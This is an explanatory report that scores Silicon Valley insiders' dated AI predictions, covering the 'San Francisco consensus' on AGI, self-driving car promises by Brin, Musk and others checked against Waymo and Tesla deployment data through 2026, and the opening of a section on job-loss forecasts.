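# How accurate Silicon Valley insiders' predictions about AI have been

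## Who counts as an insider, and how a prediction is scored

Since the mid-2010s, people who build and fund artificial intelligence (AI) in and around San Francisco have publicly predicted when cars would drive themselves, when machines would write most software, how many jobs would disappear, and when AI would match skilled people at most intellectual work, a stage usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many of these predictions included dates. By December 2026, enough of those dates had passed to check a fair number of the predictions, though the dates for some of the most ambitious were still a year or more away.

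Silicon Valley insiders see new AI systems months before the public does, and they know which experiments are working. They also use their predictions to raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments. Their record is one of the few ways to judge whether their inside knowledge outweighs their conflict of interest, and so how much to trust what they predict.

Predictions about AI already affect policy. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that US limits on selling advanced chips to China rested partly on a belief that AGI was near. On that view, the lost trade and damaged relations would hardly matter if America got there first. Farrell draws on interviews by the journalist Graham Webster, in which former members of the Biden administration recalled that some officials thought a self-improving system might be very close.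 Accepting those losses is much harder to justify if AGI is twenty years away.

### Insiders and the kinds of statement they make

In this report, an insider is someone who builds, leads or funds AI at a company in Silicon Valley or closely tied to it. Researchers employed by such a company count wherever they live, and so does Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory from London. University researchers, economists and professional forecasters do not count, even if they live in Berkeley. A few people are hard to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, published a widely read forecast in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and co-wrote another, *AI 2027*, after he left.

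News reports tend not to distinguish between four things that insiders produce. The most visible is the chief executive's public claim. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) repeats three from 2025: Sam Altman of OpenAI was "confident" that his company knew how to build AGI, Hassabis thought a system with all human cognitive abilities was "probably three to five years away", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "powerful AI" was two to three years away. Chief executives make such claims knowing that investors, recruits and regulators will hear them.

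A company target is a date that a firm sets for its own work. Managers often set ambitious targets to motivate people and expect to miss some of them, so a missed target is only weak evidence of what the firm believed would happen.

Staff opinion is harder to see from outside, and staff disagree more than the phrase "the labs believe" suggests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI timing.

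Forecasts that state a probability are the rarest kind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives about a 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted. Redwood is a safety research group, not an AI company, so this is an outsider's forecast, but the probability makes it possible to score exactly.

### The San Francisco consensus

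Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and now invests in AI and advises governments about it, gave the insiders' shared view its name. At a technology policy conference in Washington in April 2025, he called it the San Francisco consensus because "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco". He expected AGI within three to five years and defined it, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, as a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician". He expected superintelligence, meaning computers smarter than all humans put together, in about six years.

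An unsigned transcript of the remarks, *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025), includes two shorter-term predictions that Schmidt attributed to the industry: within one year, AI would replace the vast majority of programmers and equal the best graduate students in mathematics. The transcript is a weak source by itself, but its main quotations match the trade-press report.

Schmidt set out the premises that December in an essay for a Stanford Digital Economy Lab volume (2025). Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as writing that most people leading AI development agree that ever-larger models will keep producing rapid progress, that superintelligence could emerge within two to five years, and that the benefits will be unprecedented.

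The short dates depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Schmidt described how this would work in a conference talk in March 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). In his example, a company with a thousand good AI researchers switches on an AI research agent and can run as many copies as its electricity supply permits, perhaps a million. Because the field has clear tests of whether a model has improved, the copies can try things, keep what works and repeat, and progress accelerates sharply. Programming and mathematics come first in his account because a system can practise them endlessly without data from the physical world. Schmidt also said that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet".

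How many people hold this view is less clear than the word "consensus" implies. In the same talk, Schmidt attributed it to everyone in San Francisco, then corrected himself to "everyone I know, anyway", so his claim describes his acquaintances rather than a sample. In the essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt concedes that the view is common in Silicon Valley but not universal, that some leading thinkers doubt that current language models lead to AGI, and that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace. He adds that many in the Valley were far too optimistic about the internet's social effects in the 2000s. In Paris in July 2025, he had also warned that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true" (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*).

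Schmidt himself expects a longer wait than the consensus dates imply. In a July 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said the dates were "probably off by one and a half or two times". RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organisers' summary of the Paris talk, contrasts the builders' three years with his six. At Harvard that December he again doubled the San Francisco figure, according to The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025). Between his more bullish statements, he and Selina Xu wrote in an op-ed, quoted by Programmable Mutter, that it was "uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence can be achieved".

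Converting his statements into calendar dates shows how much the target moves:

| Schmidt's statement | Predicted event | Time allowed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Washington (Music Business Worldwide) | AGI | 3 to 5 years | April 2028 to April 2030 |
| April 2025, Washington (Music Business Worldwide) | Superintelligence | About 6 years | About April 2031 |
| July 2025, Paris (Sadki) | "The entire world will change" | 2 to 6 years, average 3 | July 2027 to July 2031 |
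| December 2025, Harvard (The Sociable) | Recursive self-improvement | 2 years; Schmidt himself, 4 | December 2027; December 2029 |
| December 2025, essay (Wladawsky-Berger) | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 years | December 2027 to December 2030 |
| March 2026, conference talk (The Singju Post) | Superintelligence | 2 to 3 years | March 2028 to March 2029 |

That table lists four different events under one name, so anyone testing "the consensus" has to choose a row. The predicted date for superintelligence also moved closer in less than a year, from about 2031 to 2029 at the latest.

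### What makes a prediction scorable

A prediction can be scored only if it contains an event, a date, a threshold for deciding whether the event happened, and some degree of confidence. Many insider claims have only two or three of these. In July 2025 Schmidt wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), that it was reasonable to expect "specialized AI savants in every field within five years". This claim has a date, July 2030, and high confidence, since he called it "pretty much in the bag" on a podcast, but it has no threshold. A savant might have to beat the best living specialist or merely be useful to an average one, and "every field" may or may not include nursing and plumbing. Someone in the podcast conversation already thought current models were superintelligent within their own categories. By that standard the claim was close to true when Schmidt made it, but by a strict standard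 it could still be false in 2050.

Redwood Research had the same difficulty with Anthropic's prediction. The author had to write a more precise, testable version before estimating how likely it was to come true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and asks for intermediate predictions that people could check.

AGI is the worst case because people use the word for several different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues list a range of them. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while a common survey definition requires a system to perform most human professions at the level of a typical worker. Schmidt's definition, which requires matching the smartest person in each field, is much more demanding than either, and a system could meet the survey definition years before it met his. Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey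 of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Part of that gap comes from the kind of claim. A capability claim is about what a system can do, a deployment claim is about how widely people use it, and a claim about social effect is about what that use changes in the economy or society. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same division and point out that a researcher expecting AGI by 2030 and an economist expecting no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They cite electricity, which raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They warn against assuming the same delay for AI, since software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

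Schmidt's one-year claim about programmers shows why the division matters for scoring. If AI comes to write nearly all of a company's code but the company keeps its programmers to direct the work, a prediction about capability has come true, while a prediction that AI would replace the programmers has failed. Outsiders can be late to learn that a capability prediction has come true, because a system may first exist only inside the company that built it.

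### The Brier score and the pace ratio

The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster needs an average below 0.25 to do better than always answering 50%.

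Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and overconfidence worsens the average. A person who always answers "90%" and is right nine times in ten averages 0.09. If the same person is right only half the time, the average is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering "50%". They would need to be right 70% of the time to match that 0.25. Redwood's 6% forecast will score less than 0.004 if powerful AI does not arrive by early 2027, and about 0.88 if it does.

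Few insiders state probabilities, so few of them have a Brier score. A scorer could convert "pretty much in the bag" to 95%, but that number would be the scorer's guess at what the insider meant.

The Brier score also treats an event that happens a month late the same as one that never happens. A simpler and more useful measure of lateness is the pace ratio, which is the time a prediction allowed divided by the time the event took. A product promised in two years that takes four has a pace ratio of 0.5. The ratio is below 1 when an event comes later than predicted and above 1 when it comes earlier.

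Schmidt's correction to the consensus implies a pace ratio between 0.5 and 0.67. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which is within Schmidt's range. This gives his estimate some support, but not much, because he was offering a rule of thumb and the AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario after only one year.

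Pace ratios can also be above 1. In his 2021 forecast, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. It did so in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He had allowed about four years for something that took a little over one, which gives a pace ratio of roughly 3.

If a predicted event has not happened yet, only the upper limit of its ratio is known. For example, a three-year promise still unfulfilled after five years has a ratio below 0.6. An average of completed events alone leaves out the slowest cases, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

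### Why lists of failed predictions cannot give an accuracy rate

Collections of failed technology predictions are popular, and their individual entries are often accurate. But they leave out the total number of predictions, which is needed to calculate how often the predictors were wrong. Twenty failed predictions by AI executives would be an 80% failure rate if those executives made 25 predictions in all, but a 5% failure rate if they made 400.

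People who compile predictions look for misses, since predictions that came true are dull in hindsight. They also leave out hedges. For example, a compiler could quote the San Francisco figure of two years from Schmidt's Harvard talk and omit his own estimate of four years. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* used the four-year figure in its headline.

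Forecasts that proved too cautious are the easiest to overlook, because they seldom make funny stories. Schmidt is again an example. At a security conference in 2017, he admitted that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI (Hackett, 2017, *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt*). While running Google, he had thought machine learning would not scale up or generalise beyond narrow tasks. He still predicted in 2017 that general AI was decades away, but eight years later he was telling audiences it would arrive in three to five years.

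Counting entries also misleads because many of them are not independent. Self-driving cars appear often in many of these lists partly because the same few people made the same promise year after year. Insiders also repeat one another, so ten failed claims may reflect only two or three independent judgments. A company's list of its own successes has all of these faults too, but there they make predictions look more accurate than they were.

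### Four verdicts

Each dated prediction in the sections that follow gets one of four verdicts:

- Met: the event happened by the stated date and at the stated threshold.
- Missed: the date passed and the event had not happened, or had fallen short of the threshold.
- Too cautious: the event came well before the forecaster expected it, or results passed a level that the forecaster thought out of reach.
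- Deadline not yet reached: the date falls after December 2026 and the event has not happened, however likely or unlikely it now looks.

A claim with no usable threshold gets no verdict and isn't counted. A prediction that gives a time range stays open until the end of that range, so Schmidt's prediction of AGI in three to five years doesn't expire until April 2030. His one-year prediction about programmers expired in April 2026, and the verdict depends on what happened to their jobs as well as their code.

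## Self-driving cars: what was promised and what arrived

Self-driving cars are a good first test of insiders' accuracy. The predictions go back to 2012, most of the predicted dates have passed, and companies now run paid services and file public data on rides, crashes and requests for human help. Fears that truck drivers would lose their jobs were also based on the predicted dates.

Engineers sort self-driving systems into levels. A Level 4 car drives itself without a person ready to take over, but only in a set area or in certain conditions. A Level 5 car has no such limits, and no company claims to have one. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company sells to ordinary owners, is Level 2 because a driver must watch the road.

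### The promises and their outcomes

Google had been testing self-driving cars since 2009, in a project that later became Waymo. At the signing of California's self-driving law in September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people would experience the technology. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said in a March 2015 TED talk that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. Urmson said his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

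Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune in December 2015 that "complete autonomy" was about two years away. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in a September 2016 essay that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025.

Ford and General Motors (GM) are Detroit companies, but GM's self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, was based in San Francisco. The table includes Ford for comparison. In the last column, "below" marks an event that still hasn't happened.

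| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, September 2012 | Ordinary people experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | Missed | 0.62 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | His son will not need a licence | Autumn 2019 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 | Missed | 0.49 |
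| Musk, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | First Tesla rides without a monitor in January 2026, in one city | Missed | 0.20 at most |
| Ford, August 2016 | High-volume driverless taxi with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed its partner Argo AI in 2022 | Missed | Abandoned |
| Zimmer, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | September 2021 | People still drive most Lyft rides | Missed | Below 0.5 |
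| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then | Missed | Below 0.2 |
| Nvidia and Audi, January 2017 | A Level 4 Audi on the road | 2020 | Audi sells no such car | Missed | Below 0.5 |
| GM, November 2017 | Cruise taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | A small paid service began in 2022; GM closed it in 2024 | Missed | Abandoned |
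| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Owners still cannot add their cars to the network | Missed | Below 0.23 |
| Waymo, 2024 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both opened in 2025 | Met | 1 or above |
| Musk, October 2024 | Tesla's Cybercab in production | End of 2026 | Production had begun by June 2026 | Met | At least 1.3 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid Tesla rides in Austin with nobody supervising in the car | June 2025 | January 2026 | Missed | 0.42 |
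| Musk, May 2025 | Probably 1,000 Tesla robotaxis | "Within a few months" | About 42 in Texas in mid-2026 | Missed | Below 0.6 |
| Waymo, by late 2025 | Five more cities | End of 2026 | All five open by September 2026 | Met | Above 1 |

The table lists only the best-known claims, so it can't give an accuracy rate. Every claim that driverless travel in general would arrive by a certain date failed, and the missed predictions that eventually came true took at least 1.6 times as long as promised. The three successes were company plans with deadlines no more than about two years away. Short deadlines didn't guarantee success, since Musk missed both of his 2025 robotaxi targets.

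In May 2025, a month before the Austin service opened, Musk estimated that it would start with perhaps ten cars and "probably be at 1,000 within a few months", as quoted by InsideEVs. In October he predicted 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he lowered that to about 60, double the fleet at the time, according to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

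Musk's 2019 promise depended on Tesla owners sending out their own cars to earn money from 2020. Schock (2026), in *Tesla*, reports that on 16 November 2026 Musk said trials with customers' cars might begin the following month. A few weeks earlier, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had given a date of roughly the second quarter of 2027.

Some insiders were more careful. At a festival in March 2016, a year after his TED talk, Urmson said that self-driving cars might reach people in three years or in thirty, and that both were partly right because the technology would come to easier places first. His forecast described what followed better than any single date in the table.

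### How widely insiders shared the optimism

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published his own dated forecasts, partly in reaction to a slide of industry predictions from 2017, and he has scored both sets of predictions every January since. The slide lists dates for Level 4 or Level 5 cars from carmakers such as Tesla and Ford, parts suppliers such as Continental and Nvidia, and ride companies such as Uber.

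Brooks reports that 18 of the 20 predictions on the slide had come due by January 2026. None had come true on time, and in his view none had come true since. Brooks (2024) had counted 17 failures out of 17 predictions due, with six left, which makes a total of 23 rather than 20.

The slide is better evidence than most lists of failed predictions because Brooks collected the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out, so he could not have picked them for being wrong. But the 18 failures were not independent, because the companies watched one another, competed for the same engineers, and had reason to fear that investors would punish whoever named the latest date. Brooks's strict definition of self-driving, which excludes cars that get help from remote staff, also makes it harder for any late arrival to count.

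### What had arrived by December 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet: more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, with smaller fleets elsewhere. Including the smaller fleets, the listed minimums add up to about 3,600 cars, roughly double the 1,836 that Brooks gives for August 2025.

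Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week. California's regulator publishes more detailed figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses them and reports about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Across all its cities, Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every three months, according to *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five service areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

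Waymo's safety record is good overall. The company reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which figures exist in this format. The regulator counts any contact, however minor. The best evidence on serious crashes is a 2025 paper by Waymo's own researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, they found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. They published their method, and the underlying crash reports are public.

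Waymo's cars still have trouble on freeways. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in late July. In early November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

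Tesla started much later but grew quickly in 2026. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with a company employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat. The first rides without a monitor in the car came on 22 January 2026, and InsideEVs reports that a single car gave all of them. In early June, Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin was still only about 20 cars, although Quartz (2026) reports that city officials put it at roughly 50 in a presentation. Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis that week and 577 from Waymo, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (Liu, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily.

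By late July, Tesla offered rides with nobody supervising in the car in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but its San Francisco Bay Area service still had safety drivers (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). Tesla's total without a monitor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and was close to two million by the end of that month, according to a Tencent report on Tesla's results (Su, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”*). In October, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week and Musk declared victory, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

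At the start of 2026, Brooks ranked Amazon's Zoox a very distant second to Waymo. By his account, Zoox gave free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied to join, using purpose-built vehicles without steering wheels. He did not count Tesla's monitored service as operational in the same sense.

Cruise had once been the leading self-driving car company in San Francisco. GM bought it in 2016 for a reported $1 billion and had put in another $8.2 billion by late 2023. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about twenty feet while pulling to the side of the road. California suspended the company's driverless operations, and GM closed the taxi business in December 2024.

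### Brin's claim under three readings

On 25 September 2012, Brin predicted that people would be able to ride in self-driving cars within five years. He didn't say how many people or where, so his score depends heavily on what the scorer assumes about both.

| Reading of "ordinary people can experience this" | Date reached | Years taken | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some members of the public can take driverless rides | October 2020, Phoenix suburbs | 8.0 | 5 ÷ 8.0 = 0.62 |
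| Anyone in a large city can | June 2024, San Francisco | 11.75 | 5 ÷ 11.75 = 0.43 |
| Most Americans can | Not by December 2026 | More than 14.2 | Below 5 ÷ 14.2 = 0.35 |

San Francisco is a debatable choice for the middle row. Waymo opened downtown Phoenix to the public around the end of 2022, and using that date raises the ratio to about 0.49. The bottom row is not close to changing, because the metropolitan areas around Waymo's 14 cities contain only about a fifth of the US population, and Waymo serves only parts of them.

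Brin was right if rides with a test driver behind the wheel count. In April 2017, about 4.6 years after he spoke, Waymo began taking applications from families in Phoenix for free rides of this kind. Ordinary people did then experience a car that mostly drove itself, but Brin was not promoting a taxi with a paid driver in it.

Brin was right that self-driving cars were possible, but if he meant cars with no driver, he was wrong about the date. He was still closer to the truth than people who dismissed driverless taxis as fantasy in 2012. But the difference between five years and twelve would have mattered a great deal to someone planning a city's bus network or a career in trucking.

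### Why removing the driver took so long

A car can drive well most of the time and still be far from ready to drive without a human. Suppose it makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles. Then 99 out of 100 ten-mile demonstrations would go without one, and a passenger would reasonably conclude that the problem is nearly solved. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would have made more than 33,000 serious mistakes in three months.

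A person at the wheel can quickly correct most of those mistakes, but without one they end in a blocked junction or a crash. A system that is 99% complete therefore still needs a full-time driver and saves no wages. This is why progress that looked fast in demonstrations produced almost no commercial service for years.

In an October 2025 podcast, Andrej Karpathy, who led computer vision for Tesla's Autopilot until 2022, described making self-driving cars reliable as a "march of nines". Each further nine takes about the same amount of work, so going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. Early progress therefore gives little idea of how much work remains.

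Proving that a car is safe enough is slow too. If serious failures occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, so a company needs about 3/*r* miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to road deaths. The US death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

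The same formula helps in judging company announcements. In July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no fixed meaning. Even if it means there were no serious crashes, the formula only rules out a serious-crash rate worse than about one per 127,000 miles, while human drivers in the US have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles.

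Earlier figures for the monitored fleet were poor. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and puts this at nearly four times the human rate. This comparison is rough because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't report. But those cars had an employee on board to prevent crashes.

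The two companies disagree about how to make cars reliable enough to drive themselves. Waymo designed its system from the start to work without a driver, and uses laser sensors and detailed maps. Tesla began with a driver-assistance product and has tried to improve it until it needs no driver. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called Tesla's approach a "false summit" in August 2026. Tesla's growth that autumn showed that a company can get from driver assistance to rides without a monitor, but Tesla did so about eight years after Musk's first deadline.

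### The San Francisco power cut

Some unusual events affect the whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that this was safe. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service and sent the cars back to its depots in stages.

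The confirmation step had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed here because every car needed help at once and Waymo had staffed its control rooms for an ordinary day. The company's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. Brooks compares the confirmation step to a debugging feature that engineers should have made unnecessary before launching at scale.

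The trouble in construction zones suggests that such fixes don't always work the first time. After the incidents in May 2026, Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, but six months later its cars were entering closed lanes again.

### Permits and costs

Regulators caused some of the delay. Waymo needed approval from California's utilities regulator in August 2026 before it could expand across 18 counties. Brooks notes that Tesla had promised service in six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 but was operating in none of them by then, apparently for lack of permits. Su reports that the federal road safety agency also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

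But permits can't be the main explanation. Texas required no special permit for driverless cars until 2026, and Tesla's fleet there remained tiny for a year after launch. Liu reports that Musk was waiting for a new version of the driving software before expanding the fleet. Regulation slowed companies that were ready, but most of the companies that made promises for 2019 to 2021 were never ready to launch.

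The cost of the cars also limits how fast a working service can spread. In March 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. In mid-2026 its whole fleet was about a fifth of that maximum, but this report gives the claim no verdict because "up to" sets no minimum. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, should be cheaper to run at scale, and about 300 were in service in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Tesla, which relies on cameras, opened orders for the Cybercab at $29,990 in November.

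A robotaxi service can lose money even if its cars are cheap. Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told Liu's newspaper that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, data, roadside crews and remote staff make up a large share of the cost. Driving without passengers adds to the cost. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The share may have risen because the fleet grew faster than demand, or because cars were driving around areas that Waymo was about to open.

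Many of the people who made these predictions had spent their careers in software, where companies can copy a finished program at almost no cost. A taxi service needs cars, depots, cleaners and chargers in every new city. Even after the technology worked in San Francisco, these requirements kept it from reaching most of the country within a year or two.

### Does a car with remote help drive itself?

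Brooks argues that much of what companies call driverless isn't, since "driverless means that there is no human involved in the actual driving". In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per car. Brooks had taken almost forty rides in Cruise cars and believed they were driving themselves. He concluded that the industry had fooled him.

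Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that staff assisted the cars only 2 to 4% of the time. He said the cars sent requests for help before it was certain they needed it, and often resolved the problem before anyone looked. Many of the other requests were for a quick confirmation. He said the figure of 1.5 workers per car probably included people who cleaned and charged the cars.

The engineering standard that defines the levels, SAE International's J3016, supports Vogt on the definition. It permits remote staff to advise a Level 4 car that can't proceed, as long as the car does the steering and braking itself. Someone who steers remotely counts as a driver. Brooks accepts that giving remote advice differs from steering remotely. He once watched a Waymo try three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house, sit still for a while, then turn around and leave. He inferred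 that a person had eventually told it where to go.

His better argument is that companies wanted driverless taxis in order to stop paying drivers, and paying remote staff reduces the saving. In 2024 nobody outside the companies could tell by how much, but California's figures now permit an estimate. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles, or roughly 1,760 a day. If each took five minutes of someone's time, which is only an assumption, the total would be about 147 hours a day, or 18 people working eight-hour shifts to serve more than 2,000 cars.

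That estimate leaves out requests that staff answer while a car is still moving, workers on standby, and the gig workers whom Waymo pays about $20 to close a door a passenger left open. Even with several times as many people, Waymo would use far fewer than one per car. So Brooks was right that companies had presented their cars as more independent than they were, but by late 2026 remote help was too rare for Waymo's service to count as disguised human driving. But the rate of help per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so the need for help is still growing with the fleet.

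Tesla also relies on staff to move stuck Cybercabs remotely, and the software that would let a private owner do so isn't finished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Musk nevertheless said at the meeting on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" of the cars before the end of the year.

### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks mostly forecast that an event would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a pessimist could be right every time by naming distant dates. It is more useful to check how close his dates were to what happened.

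| Brooks's forecast, January 2018 | No earlier than | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Met, if suburbs don't count |
| A freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together | 2024 | None by the start of 2024 | Met |
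| Taxi services in 10 major cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | No service uses cars this way | Met |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 14, with dedicated cars | Deadline not yet reached |
| Driverless taxis in a major city that pick up and drop off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 | Too cautious |
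| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | None | Deadline not yet reached |

Brooks only partly accepts the verdict that he was too cautious. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years earlier than he predicted, but he withholds full credit because Waymo uses remote staff and its cars don't always stop exactly where a passenger wants. Waymo's cars now stop for help so seldom that his refusal is hard to defend. His prediction was too late by about as many years as Brin's was too early.

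He judges that he was "a little too optimistic" overall across his 2018 forecasts, which also covered space travel and electric cars. Enthusiasts called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. The share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, after buyers rushed to claim an expiring tax credit. His clearest error on driverless taxis, however, was being too pessimistic.

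Brooks has also been too dismissive of Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Eight months later Tesla put such a taxi, the Cybercab, into service in Austin. Brooks still predicts that only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US in the decade to January 2036.

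## Jobs: predicted losses and measured effects

A prediction about jobs can fail even if the technology arrives on time, whereas most predictions about self-driving cars failed because the technology was late. Employment also rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to AI, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. By December 2026 the deadline for the best-known older prediction about jobs had passed, but the most alarming recent ones run to 2030.

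### Doctors and radiologists

Vinod Khosla, a prominent Silicon Valley investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems, argued in Fortune in December 2012 that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do. Press reports of a speech he gave that summer attributed a much bigger claim to him, that technology would replace 80% of doctors. Neither claim can be judged right or wrong, because Khosla didn't say whether he was counting decisions, hours or visits. Millions of people now ask chatbots about their symptoms, so software handles some of what doctors did in 2012, but the United States has more practising doctors than it had then.

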